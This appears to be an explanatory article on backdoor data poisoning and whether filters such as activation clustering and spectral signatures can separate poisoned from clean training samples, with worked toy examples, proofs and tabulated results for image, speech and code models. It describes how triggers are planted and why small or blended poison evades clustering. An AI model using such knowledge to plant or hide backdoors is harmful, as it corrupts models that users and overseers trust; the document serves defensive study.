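# Can poisoned training samples be told apart from clean ones in shared multitask embeddings?

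## What does it mean for poisoned samples to be separable?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model through its training data. The model works normally unless an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, in which case it gives the output the attacker chose. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) provides the standard example, a road-sign classifier that recognises ordinary stop signs but classifies a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The training samples that the attacker alters to plant the backdoor are called poisoned, and the rest are called clean. The target class is the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive.

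Several defences try to find and delete poisoned samples by examining how a trained network represents each sample internally. They rely on the separability assumption, which is that poisoned and clean samples with the same label form distinct groups in these representations. Researchers developed this assumption with models trained on one task. Whether it also holds for models trained on several tasks depends a good deal on what "separable" means.

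### One backdoor from start to finish

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels and 5,000 training images per label. In one of their attacks, the attacker takes pictures of aeroplanes, turns a single pixel near the bottom right grey, labels the pictures "bird" and adds them to the collection. Someone else then trains a classifier on the collection in the ordinary way, adjusting the network's weights until its outputs match the labels as well as possible. The altered aeroplanes count towards that match like any other image. They don't look like birds, but the grey pixel always appears with the label "bird", so linking the two is an easy way to fit these images. With as few as 250 altered images, Tran and colleagues obtained models that assigned close to 90% of test images containing the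 attacker's alteration to the class the attacker had chosen.

Accuracy on the ordinary test images stayed at 92–93%, the same as a model trained on clean data. A user who checks the model on held-out data therefore sees nothing wrong, because those data do not contain the trigger. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) report a similar case with even less poison in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They stamped a small patch on 150 images, and the backdoor then worked on 99.9% of triggered inputs. Clean accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 92.0% without poison.

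*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) formalizes the attacker's problem. The attacker can alter a small fraction of the training set, choosing which samples to change and how. The attack must be effective, meaning that a model trained on the altered set responds to the trigger, and imperceptible, meaning that the same model performs about as well on clean inputs as it would have without the attack.

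### What the attacker and the defender control

In the scenario Gu and colleagues consider, the user outsources all of the training to an attacker, who may change the data, the training procedure or the weights. The user never trains on the poisoned data and cannot filter them.

Filters are meant for a setting in which the attacker controls some of the data and the defender trains the model. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, describe this as the use of a third-party dataset, where the attacker can manipulate only the dataset and the defender controls the training, the finished model and how it runs. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, mention an attacker who leaves altered samples on the internet for people collecting training data to pick up. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting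 Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, point to crowdsourced labels and customer reviews as other possible sources of poison. Even though the attacker doesn't control training, Tran and colleagues allow them to know the network's architecture and the training algorithm.

The defender can train a first model on the suspect data, inspect any part of it, delete samples and retrain. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class, or whether the dataset contains any poison. A large set of verified clean samples would help but is hard to assemble, and Chen and colleagues designed their filter to work without one.

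### Dirty labels, clean labels and the amount of poison

The aeroplanes labelled "bird" are dirty-label poison, because the attacker changes both the input and its label. Anyone looking at such a picture can see that the label is wrong. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), saw this as the weakness of the standard attack and developed a clean-label alternative, in which the attacker alters only samples that already belong to the target class. Adding a trigger to real birds is not enough, since the network can classify them from their ordinary features without relying much on the trigger. They therefore also changed the pictures slightly to make them harder to classify, which makes the trigger more useful to the network.

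The distinction between dirty-label and clean-label poison affects what a filter can detect. Dirty-label samples differ from clean samples with the same label in both their trigger and their content, as when an aeroplane is labelled as a bird. Clean-label samples differ mainly in the trigger and in whatever the attacker did to obscure the original features. Most of the evidence on multitask models concerns dirty-label poison.

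It also matters which set of samples the poisoned ones are counted against. The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that the attacker poisons. The poisoned fraction is the share of samples with the target label that are poisoned, which is the relevant quantity for a filter that examines one class at a time. Guo and colleagues define both and use separate symbols for them, but many papers report only one.

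The gap can be large. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, attacked a speech model that, among other things, recognises six emotions. They gave each training sample a 7.5% chance of poisoning and left it alone if it already belonged to the target class. Suppose that the six emotions are equally common, with 1,000 recordings each. The five other classes then lose 7.5% of their 5,000 recordings, or 375, to the target class. That class now holds 1,375 recordings, of which 375 are poisoned:

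375 / 1,375 ≈ 27%.

For K equal classes and a poisoning rate r applied outside the target class, the poisoned fraction is (K − 1)r / (1 + (K − 1)r). At the same 7.5% rate, the fraction is about 7% with two classes and about 40% with ten. (Poisoned samples make up 6.25% of all 6,000 recordings, slightly less than the nominal rate, because samples of the target class are exempt.) Chen and colleagues measure poison as a share of the target class, so their figures of 10% and 15% are poisoned fractions and must be converted before they can be compared with a 7.5% poisoning rate.

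### Embeddings, for one task and for several

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. A layer's output is the embedding of the input at that layer, which many papers call "activations" or a "latent representation". The embedding has 64 numbers in the small image network that Qi and colleagues used for their main experiments, and 1,024 in three of the four speech encoders that Fortier and colleagues tested. Each embedding can be thought of as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

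In a classifier, the last layer divides this space into regions with flat boundaries and assigns a label to each region. Every input classified as a bird lies in the bird region, but these inputs need not lie close together. Chen and colleagues' intuition was that a real bird and a triggered aeroplane should have different activations, because the network detects bird features in the first and aeroplane features plus the trigger in the second. Qi and colleagues state the full assumption that poisoned and clean samples of the target class form separate clusters, while the samples of every other class form only one. The second part is also needed because a filter that finds two clusters in an unpoisoned class will raise a false alarm or delete good data.

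Separability is an assumption about how networks happen to learn, and some assumption is unavoidable. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nothing in the data itself marks a trigger as malicious. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in the training set without changing the labels. A hat on a cat is rare but legitimate content, yet they could then push a classifier towards "cat" by adding a hat to a picture of something else.

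One encoder, the part of a network that produces embeddings, can also serve several tasks. In the speech model of Fortier and colleagues, later parts of the system use an audio encoder's output to answer questions in text about what the speaker said and about the speaker's sex, age and emotion. If a woman in her thirties says angrily that it is eleven o'clock, the output must contain information about the words, the voice, the cues to age and the tone for all four answers to be right. This output is a vector called a shared multitask embedding. If an attacker falsifies only the emotion labels, the trigger still leaves its trace in the same vector, alongside the information that the other three tasks use.

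### Separable without labels, and with them

Principal component analysis, a standard tool in these clustering filters, finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Keeping only the first few directions shrinks a long embedding to a short one. Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of reduction (they preferred a related method) because near and far points are harder to tell apart by distance in very many dimensions.

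K-means then sorts the points into k groups, where the user chooses k. It places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This procedure tries to minimise the total squared distance between points and their centres. It can settle on a poor solution, so users commonly run it from several starting positions and keep the best result. With k set to 2, it returns two groups even if the class contains no poison.

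The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits the data. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own group and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), and the score of the grouping is the average over all points. A value near 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart. A negative value means that points lie, on average, nearer to another group than to their own.

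Two invented sets of six points show what these tools can and cannot find. Each set represents the two-dimensional embeddings of one target class.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean points | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | (0,0), (1,0), (9,0), (10,0) |
| Poisoned points | (5,0), (5,1) | (0,2), (10,2) |
| Best split by k-means, k = 2 | clean from poisoned | left from right |
| Silhouette score of that split | 0.76 | 0.81 |
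| Silhouette score of the true division, clean from poisoned | 0.76 | −0.18 |
| Does a straight line divide clean from poisoned? | yes | yes |

In Set A the poison is the main source of variation, and k-means finds it unaided. In Set B the clean points vary widely from left to right, and the poison shifts points up by a small, constant amount. K-means splits left from right and puts one poisoned point in each group. Its silhouette score is even higher than in Set A, so a defender who trusted the score would be more confident in a wrong answer. Principal component analysis makes this worse, because the horizontal direction carries 96% of the variance, and if the defender keeps only that direction, both poisoned points land exactly on top of clean ones. Yet a horizontal line at height 1 separates the poisoned points from the clean ones perfectly.

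Poisoned samples can be separable in two senses. They are separable without labels if a method can isolate them without using labels that mark which samples are poisoned. They are separable with labels if a boundary divides poisoned samples from clean ones, though finding it may require knowing which are which. Set A is separable in both senses. Set B is separable with labels, but k-means cannot separate it without them. A filter needs separability without labels, because a defender who already knew which samples were poisoned would delete them. Separability without labels also depends on the method, so another one may succeed where k-means fails.

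Published measurements do not always test the same sense of "separable". Chen and colleagues compute the silhouette score on the groups that k-means returns, as a defender would have to. Qi and colleagues compute it on the true division into poisoned and clean samples, which requires already knowing which samples are poisoned. They also use that knowledge to fit a support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best divides the two groups. When they designed poison to evade clustering, the activation-clustering filter of Chen and colleagues removed none of it. The support vector machine still showed a difference between the two groups, though a much smaller one than for ordinary attacks.

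When a test uses labels to fit a boundary between poisoned and clean samples, the boundary counts as evidence only if it also separates samples that weren't used to fit it. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide 1,025 points in general position to match any labels, even random ones.

### How to score a filter

A filter's elimination rate is the share of poisoned samples it removes, and its sacrifice rate is the share of clean samples it removes. A filter with a small sacrifice rate can still remove many clean samples. At a rate of 4.3%, it would remove roughly 2,150 clean images from a training set of 50,000.

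The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's output. Guo and colleagues exclude inputs of the target class, since a correct answer on those would look like a success for the attacker. A filter should be judged by the attack success rate after the defender has removed the suspected samples and trained a new model, and the elimination rate doesn't determine that figure. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, Tran and colleagues' spectral-signature filter removed about 63% of the poisoned images in each of two attacks, leaving about 55 of 150 in the training set. Attack success fell from 95.3% to 1.1% when the trigger varied from image to image, but only from 96.5% to 96.4% when the trigger worked only on images of one class.

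## How do activation clustering and spectral signatures find poisoned samples?

Activation clustering (Chen et al., 2018) and spectral signatures (Tran et al., 2018) both examine the training samples' embeddings one class at a time. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups, then checks whether one of them is poisoned. The spectral-signature filter ranks the samples in each class along a single direction and removes those at the top.

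*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) reports that researchers still widely use these versions as reference defences. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source security library, provides both filters in its *art.defences.detector.poison* module, whose documentation includes a warning about the limitations of activation clustering.

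### Activation clustering, step by step

The defender first trains the network on all of the data, including the poison, then runs every training sample through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. Chen and colleagues found that detection improved when they used this layer alone. They reason that earlier layers represent low-level features, which have little to do with poison and may only add noise.

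Next the defender sorts the activations by class. (The published pseudocode sorts them by the class the network predicts, not by the label in the dataset. When a backdoor works the two mostly agree, because the network has learned to give triggered samples the target label.)

The defender then reduces the dimension of each class's activations with independent component analysis, which chooses directions that make the samples' coordinates as statistically independent of one another as possible, whereas principal component analysis ranks directions by variance. Chen and colleagues kept ten components and got roughly the same results with six and with fourteen. Finally, the defender uses k-means to split the reduced activations into two clusters. Chen and colleagues also tried three other clustering methods, but k-means gave the best combination of speed and accuracy.

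K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, because two centres almost always fit the points more closely than one. Suppose the points of a clean class lie evenly along a line of length 1. With one centre in the middle, the average squared distance to the centre is 1/12. Splitting the line into two equal clusters, each with its own centre, lowers the average to 1/48, so k-means splits the class even though it contains only one group. The clean classes that Chen and colleagues examined in real data also split, into clusters whose shares ranged from 47% and 53% to 30% and 70%.

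### Deciding whether a cluster is poison

Every class yields two clusters, so the defender needs a rule for telling a poisoned class from a clean one, and Chen and colleagues propose three.

Exclusionary reclassification retrains the network without the suspected cluster, then classifies the left-out samples with the new network. If the cluster was clean, most of its samples should receive the label they already had. If it was poison, the new network has never learned the trigger, so it should classify a triggered stop sign as a stop sign. Let *l* be the number of samples that receive their own label, and *p* the number that receive the most common other label. The cluster counts as poison if *l*/*p* falls below a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set to 1 by default. In that case, the most common other label also indicates which class the attacker took the samples from. The method requires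 an extra training run.

Comparing the clusters' relative sizes takes less computation. If the defender believes that an attacker could have poisoned at most a certain percentage of a class, any cluster containing less than that percentage of the class is suspect (or exactly that percentage, in Chen and colleagues' workshop version). This relies on clean classes splitting into clusters fairly evenly.

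The remaining rule uses the silhouette score of the two clusters. A high score means two clusters describe the class well. The defender then treats the smaller cluster as poison, assuming the attacker can't have poisoned more than half of the class. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 when the defender has no clean data for comparison.

### What the 2018 tests of activation clustering found

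Chen and colleagues tested the filter on two image datasets and one text dataset. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner of some images and labelled each altered digit as the next one up, with nine becoming zero. In LISA, a set of traffic-sign images taken from driving videos, they repeated the stop-sign attack from *BadNets* with a sticky note as the trigger. In a set of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

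With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the filter classified 99.97% of samples correctly as clean or poisoned. A filter that deleted nothing would still be 90% accurate, so the F1 score is a stricter measure. It is the harmonic mean of the elimination rate and the share of deleted samples that are in fact poisoned, so it is high only when both are high. The filter's F1 score was 99.96%. When Chen and colleagues ran the same procedure on the raw pixels, accuracy fell to 58.6% and F1 to 15.8%. With a third of each class poisoned, the F1 score on raw pixels rose to 86.4%, but it was still lower than the score on the network's activations.

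The filter made no errors on the traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on the reviews with 10%. Chen and colleagues could not test smaller amounts on the traffic signs, because they failed to plant a backdoor when 10% or less of the target class was poison. They also merged several digits into one class and drew poison from several classes at once, and the results were nearly as good.

These figures measure how well k-means separated the samples. Chen and colleagues report separate results for the decision rules on ten classes, each examined with and without poison. The table shows six of those classes.

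| Class | *l*/*p* after retraining: poisoned, clean | Smaller cluster: poisoned, clean | Silhouette score: poisoned, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 0, 8.92 | 15%, 42% | 0.33, 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 0.01, 8.35 | 15%, 43% | 0.10, 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 0, 15.47 | 15%, 30% | 0.22, 0.09 |
| Speed-limit signs | 0.13, 3.54 | 15%, 37% | 0.13, 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 0, 5.83 | 29%, 45% | 0.09, 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 0.01, 315.5 | 9%, 44% | 0.30, 0.07 |

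Retraining separated poisoned classes from clean ones most clearly. Its score was at most 0.13 for poisoned classes and at least 3.54 for clean ones, so a threshold of 1 classified them all correctly. Chen and colleagues recommend it over the other two rules.

Relative cluster size identified poisoned classes when poison made up 15% of a class or less. But the warning-sign class was 30% poison, and its smaller cluster held 29% of the class, while the smaller cluster of clean fours held 30%. A defender looking only at sizes could not tell these cases apart. The 27% poisoned fraction calculated above for six equal classes is in the same range.

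In Tamang's experiments with CIFAR-10, the size rule both flagged clean images and missed poisoned ones. Tamang flagged the smaller cluster whenever it held at most 35% of its class. On clean data, this raised no false alarms in three of five training runs, but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seed, and Tamang has no firm explanation for the different results. When Tamang poisoned 5,000 images, half of the target class was poison. The rule treats an even split as a sign of a clean class, so it flagged nothing in any run, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered inputs. The study used a small network trained for only ten passes through the data, so its exact rates may not carry over to better models.

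The silhouette rule was the least reliable. Across all ten classes, a threshold of 0.10 would have caught nine of the poisoned versions but also flagged three of the clean ones. A threshold of 0.15 would have raised no false alarms but caught only seven. Chen and colleagues write that each class scored higher when poisoned than when clean, but the warning signs scored 0.09 whether poisoned or clean. A low silhouette score is also weak evidence that clustering has failed. K-means separated poisoned from clean twos almost perfectly, yet its clusters scored 0.10, far below the 0.76 of the invented Set A.

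A defender can also look at the clusters directly. For images, Chen and colleagues averaged the pictures in each cluster or arranged them in a mosaic, where the sticky notes on the stop signs were easy to see. For the reviews, they used a topic model, which picks out words that tend to occur together. The smaller cluster held 479 reviews, and its main words included the attacker's signature as well as "good" and "fun", which are odd in negative reviews.

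Once the defender has found the poisoned samples, they can repair the model by deleting them and retraining from scratch. Chen and colleagues propose a faster method, which is to restore the poisoned samples' original labels and continue training on them. On MNIST, this took 14 passes through those samples, while training a new model took 80 passes through the full data. In a test with 33% poison, the method reduced error rates on a mixture of clean and poisoned data from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

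### Why Chen and colleagues expected two clusters

A network with a successful backdoor must still tell ordinary nines from ordinary zeros. Chen and colleagues therefore expected the activations of triggered nines labelled "zero" to somewhat resemble those of other nines, and so differ from those of real zeros. In a plot of activations from one of their merged-class tests, the poisoned samples were close to clean samples of their original digits.

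Training never requires the network to distinguish one zero from another, so they also expected clean zeros to differ less from each other than from nines. Otherwise, k-means might divide the class by handwriting style instead of by poison. The argument depends on dirty labels too, because clean-label poison has no other class to resemble.

### Spectral signatures, step by step

Tran and colleagues took their embeddings from a slightly earlier part of the network. They report results for the second-to-last residual unit, a block of layers near the output, because the filter removed the most poison there on average. It also worked on many of the other late layers.

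For each class, the defender computes the average embedding and subtracts it from every sample's embedding. They put the results into a matrix with one row per sample and find its top right singular vector, written *v*. This is the direction of length 1 along which the samples vary most, the same direction that principal component analysis lists first. If *r* is a sample's embedding and *m* the class average, the sample's outlier score is

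((*r* − *m*) · *v*)².

The dot product measures how far the sample lies from the average along *v*, and squaring it makes the score the same in both directions.

The score works on Set A but fails on Set B, the two invented sets of six points from the previous section. In Set A the points vary most from left to right, so *v* is horizontal. The two poisoned points score 9, and the clean ones score 4, 4, 1 and 1. In Set B *v* is also horizontal, but both poisoned points and two of the clean points score 25. A vertical *v* would have separated the poisoned points, which would score 1.78, from the clean ones, which would score 0.44. But the filter uses only the direction of greatest variance, which the poison in Set B barely affects.

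The algorithm then deletes the 1.5ε highest-scoring samples from each class, where ε is an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples and the extra half is a margin for error. It never decides whether a class contains poison, so it doesn't need the decision rules that activation clustering does, but it deletes more clean data. With a bound of 500 on CIFAR-10, it would delete 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total. At most 500 of these are poisoned, so the defender loses at least 7,000 clean images, or 14% of the training set. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox assumes by default that 33% of the data is poisoned and keeps the multiplier of 1.5, so by the same rule it would delete about half of every class.

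Tran and colleagues expected poisoned samples to stand out in the embedding because the trigger is such a useful clue that the network should amplify it from layer to layer until the difference is large. This explanation doesn't require the poisoned samples to resemble another class, but the amplified trigger must outweigh the ordinary variation among clean samples. In their experiments, the signal was too weak to detect in the raw images, and neither the length of the embeddings nor their position along a random direction cleanly separated the two groups.

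### When does the top direction reveal the poison?

Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the filter is sure to work. Let *D* be the distribution of the clean embeddings in a class and *W* that of the poisoned ones. The class as a whole is a mixture *F*, in which a fraction ε comes from *W* and the rest from *D*. (In the algorithm ε was a number of samples. Here it is the poisoned fraction, and it must be less than 1/2.) Write μ_F for the mean of the mixture and *v* for its direction of greatest variance. *D* and *W* are ε-spectrally separable if there is a distance *t* such that

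- less than a fraction ε of clean samples lie farther than *t* from μ_F along *v*, and
- less than a fraction ε of poisoned samples lie closer than *t*.

The definition still allows some errors. With 10% poison, the clean samples beyond *t* could number almost as many as the poisoned ones. If those clean samples had the highest scores, deleting 1.5ε would leave some of the poison behind.

The lemma states how far apart the two groups must be. Let μ_D and μ_W be their means, and suppose that neither group has a variance greater than σ² in any direction. Then *D* and *W* are ε-spectrally separable if

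‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The left side is the squared distance between the means. With 10% poison, the means must be about 7.7σ apart, and with 5%, about 11σ apart. Less poison requires a larger gap because a smaller group adds less to the variance of the whole class.

The proof first shows that *v* must point roughly from one mean to the other. Let Δ = μ_D − μ_W. The variance of the mixture along any direction *u* has two parts. One is the variance inside the two groups, which is at most σ². The other comes from the distance between them and equals ε(1 − ε)(*u* · Δ)². Along Δ itself, the second part alone is ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Since *v* is the direction of greatest variance, its total must be at least as large:

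ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ σ² + ε(1 − ε)(*v* · Δ)².

If ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, the σ² term contributes little to the total. Rearranging gives (*v* · Δ)² ≥ ⅔‖Δ‖² for every ε below 1/2, so the two means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along *v*.

The rest of the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a fraction σ²/*s*² of a group lies farther than *s* from its mean along a given direction. Setting *s* = σ/√ε makes that fraction ε, so nearly all of each group lies within σ/√ε of its mean. The means are at least twice that far apart, so a threshold between them separates nearly all of one group from nearly all of the other.

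The score measures distance from the mean of the whole class, which includes the poisoned samples and is therefore shifted towards them. Along *v*, the clean mean lies ε|*v* · Δ| from the class mean, and the poisoned mean lies (1 − ε)|*v* · Δ| from it. This shift hardly matters when ε is small. At ε = 0.1, the argument as sketched here needs a constant of about 7.4 instead of 6. Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary, and they use 10 in a version for finite samples.

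At ε = 1/2, both means are equally far from the class mean, so the score can't separate the groups however large the gap between them is. This would account for a result that Tamang lists as unexplained. In the CIFAR-10 runs where half of the target class was poison, spectral scores ranked poisoned images above clean ones with an AUROC of just 0.545, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues' filter worked in two cases that didn't meet it. Adding 500 aeroplanes to the 5,000 birds moved the class mean by 6.19. This shift equals ε times the gap between the group means, and ε is 500/5,500, so the gap was about 68 and its square about 4,640. The largest singular value of the clean birds, 1,194, corresponds to a variance of about 285 in their widest direction. With σ² at least that large, the lemma requires a squared gap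 of at least 18,800, four times the actual one. For cars labelled as cats, the squared gap was just under half of what the lemma requires. Yet in the tests with 500 poisoned images, the filter never left more than seven of them in the bird or cat class of the main network. A defender couldn't check the condition, since computing the two means requires knowing which samples are poisoned.

### What the 2018 tests of spectral signatures found

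Tran and colleagues chose pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and marked images with a single pixel, an X, or an L. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a target class of 5,000 and called these amounts 5% and 10%, although the poisoned images made up 4.8% and 9.1% of the resulting class. The rows below include some of the least successful cases. The last column gives the success rate for a network trained only on clean data, which sometimes confuses the two classes even without a backdoor.

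| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before filtering | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Attack success with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 500 | 94.3% | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
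| Cat (another attack) | 500 | 99.1% | 0 | 8.2% | 8.0% |

In every row, attack success after retraining is within one percentage point of the clean network's, so the 8.2% in the last row comes almost entirely from ordinary confusion between classes. The filter left the most poisoned images where the backdoor had worked least well, as in the first row. This fits the explanation that training amplifies the trigger, since a network that has learned the trigger poorly should amplify it less. The remaining poisoned images did little harm in these tests, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92–93% even though the filter also removed some clean images.

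In 2018, Tran and colleagues called spectral signatures a property of all backdoor attacks then known. Later results were less uniform, even for single-pixel triggers. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) labelled trucks as deer. The spectral filter cut attack success from 94.2% to 0.4% with 500 poisoned images, but only from 89.0% to 88.0% with 250. They trace such failures to the problem in Set B, where clean samples vary more in some other direction than the poison does in its own. A version of the clustering filter left attack success at 82.0% even with 500 poisoned images, although they specified which cluster it should delete from.

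Simple triggers still tend to leave a clear trace in the embeddings. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen et al., 2026) compared ten attacks on image classifiers. Fixed patches and blended patterns generally produced large differences between triggered and clean embeddings, while attacks designed to reduce those differences produced small ones.

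## When do poisoned and clean samples overlap in models trained on one task?

In a model trained on one task, standard attacks usually leave the poisoned samples in a separate group, but a filter can still miss it. The clearest evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who tested four filters against the same six attacks on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 poisoned images, which is 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class. The 2018 tests of activation clustering used 10% or more.

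### Six attacks and four filters

The attacks differ mainly in their triggers. BadNet stamps a small patch on the image, and Blend lays a faint picture over all of it. ISSBA and Dynamic use triggers that vary from image to image. CL is the clean-label attack from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. TaCT is source-specific, meaning its patch works only on images of one class.

Qi and colleagues tested SCAn and SPECTRE as well as activation clustering and spectral signatures. SCAn uses a statistical test to check whether a class contains two groups, and SPECTRE rescales the embeddings before it looks for outliers. The table gives each filter's elimination rate and the silhouette score of the true division into poisoned and clean samples.

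| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 0.47 |
| Dynamic | 30.6% | 87.8% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 0.44 |
| CL | 33.3% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 0.40 |
| ISSBA | 0.0% | 63.5% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 0.39 |
| TaCT | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.29 |
| Blend | 0.0% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.26 |

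SPECTRE removed at least 96.4% of the poisoned samples in every attack and only 0.2% of the clean images. The poison was therefore separable without labels in all six cases, including the two in which activation clustering removed nothing. If Qi and colleagues had tested only activation clustering, ISSBA's poisoned samples would have seemed to overlap with the clean ones.

The silhouette score doesn't predict which filter will work either. CL and ISSBA have almost the same score, but activation clustering did better on CL and SCAn did better on ISSBA. Because clean images make up about 97% of the class, the score mostly measures how far a typical clean image is from the poison relative to its distance from other clean images. At a score of 0.26, the poison is roughly 1.35 times as far away as the other clean images, and at 0.47 it is roughly 1.9 times as far.

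The test conditions favoured the filters. Qi and colleagues trained models with and without data augmentation (random flips and crops) and reported whichever result was better for the defence. They also set the number of deletions for spectral signatures and SPECTRE from the true amount of poison, which a defender would have to guess. Spectral signatures could delete 225 images from each class, enough to remove all 150 poisoned images, but in the Blend attack it caught only about 81 of them.

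Against the Dynamic attack, spectral signatures left about 18 poisoned images on average, and the backdoor still worked on 72.4% of triggered inputs after retraining. SPECTRE left almost none, and the success rate fell to 7.7%.

### Why activation clustering removed nothing

Activation clustering had sacrifice and elimination rates of 0.0% against both Blend and ISSBA, so it flagged no cluster in any class. At first glance, the decision rule seems to have failed to flag poison that k-means had found.

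The filter's decision rule makes it unlikely that k-means isolated the poison. Qi and colleagues set the filter to remove any cluster containing less than 35% of its class, the same limit that Tamang uses. A cluster of only poison would have contained about 3% of the class, so the filter would have deleted it. The filter deleted nothing, so k-means must have split the target class into two larger groups, with the poison inside one of them or spread over both.

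*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) reports a more direct measurement from models that process program code. In one case, only 0.3% of the samples in the smaller cluster were poisoned. In Chen and colleagues' image tests, by contrast, k-means separated poisoned samples from clean ones almost perfectly.

The amount of poison accounts for at least part of the difference. As Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, point out, k-means copes badly with clusters of very unequal size. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that the poison makes up a fraction ε of the class and that its mean lies a distance Δ from the clean mean. Giving the poison its own centre reduces the average squared distance to the centres, which k-means tries to minimise, by

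ε(1 − ε)Δ².

K-means could instead cut the whole class in half across some other direction in which it varies widely. If the samples follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in that direction, this reduces the average by (2/π)σ², or about 0.64σ². Isolating the poison is the better split only if

Δ > 0.8σ / √(ε(1 − ε)).

The gap must exceed about 1.7σ when a third of the class is poisoned, 2.7σ when 10% is, and 4.7σ when 3% is. A small group of poisoned samples can therefore be quite distinct and still be obscured by ordinary variation among the clean samples.

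Near this threshold, small differences between training runs could decide the outcome, and the three-run means that Qi and colleagues report suggest that they did. Against CL, activation clustering removed 33.3% of the poison, and attack success after retraining was 62.2%, almost exactly two thirds of the original 93.6%. Both figures fit one run in which the filter found all the poison and two in which it found none. The TaCT results fit the same pattern. The 33% elimination rate therefore probably doesn't mean that the filter reliably finds a third of the poison.

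### More poison, and less

Qi and colleagues also repeated the comparison with 300 poisoned images, or about 6% of the target class. (For TaCT they counted 150 harmless triggered images with correct labels towards the 300, so its results did not change.)

| Attack | Activation clustering: 150, 300 | Spectral signatures: 150, 300 | SPECTRE: 150, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0%, 100.0% | 98.0%, 100.0% | 100.0%, 100.0% |
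| Dynamic | 30.6%, 95.7% | 87.8%, 72.3% | 99.8%, 100.0% |
| CL | 33.3%, 100.0% | 94.4%, 100.0% | 100.0%, 100.0% |
| ISSBA | 0.0%, 0.0% | 63.5%, 19.3% | 100.0%, 99.7% |
| Blend | 0.0%, 85.3% | 53.8%, 67.0% | 96.4%, 98.7% |

Activation clustering improved sharply on three attacks, as expected from the calculation. The result for Blend is less impressive than it looks, because the filter also deleted 16.1% of the clean images, or about 8,000. That is too many to have come from the target class alone, so the filter must have flagged clusters in several clean classes too.

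ISSBA is the exception, because with twice as much poison, activation clustering still found none of it and spectral signatures found a smaller share than before. Qi and colleagues don't explain this. SPECTRE removed nearly all of the poison at both amounts, so the poisoned samples could still be told apart from the clean ones.

Reducing the amount of poison doesn't necessarily make poisoned and clean samples overlap. With 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 84% of the Blend poison and all of the TaCT poison. The Blend backdoor was also weaker at that level, working on 69.7% of triggered inputs instead of 89.0%.

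Too much poison causes a different problem. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a large re-evaluation of backdoor defences, tested spectral signatures on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images each. It reports attack success after filtering, averaged over several attacks and network types. The middle column below shows its poisoning rates converted with the earlier formula for equal classes, assuming dirty labels and a single target class.

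| Poisoning rate | Poisoned fraction | Average attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 41.4% |
| 1% | 50% | 63.5% |
| 5% | 83% | 79.6% |
| 20% | 95% | 95.3% |

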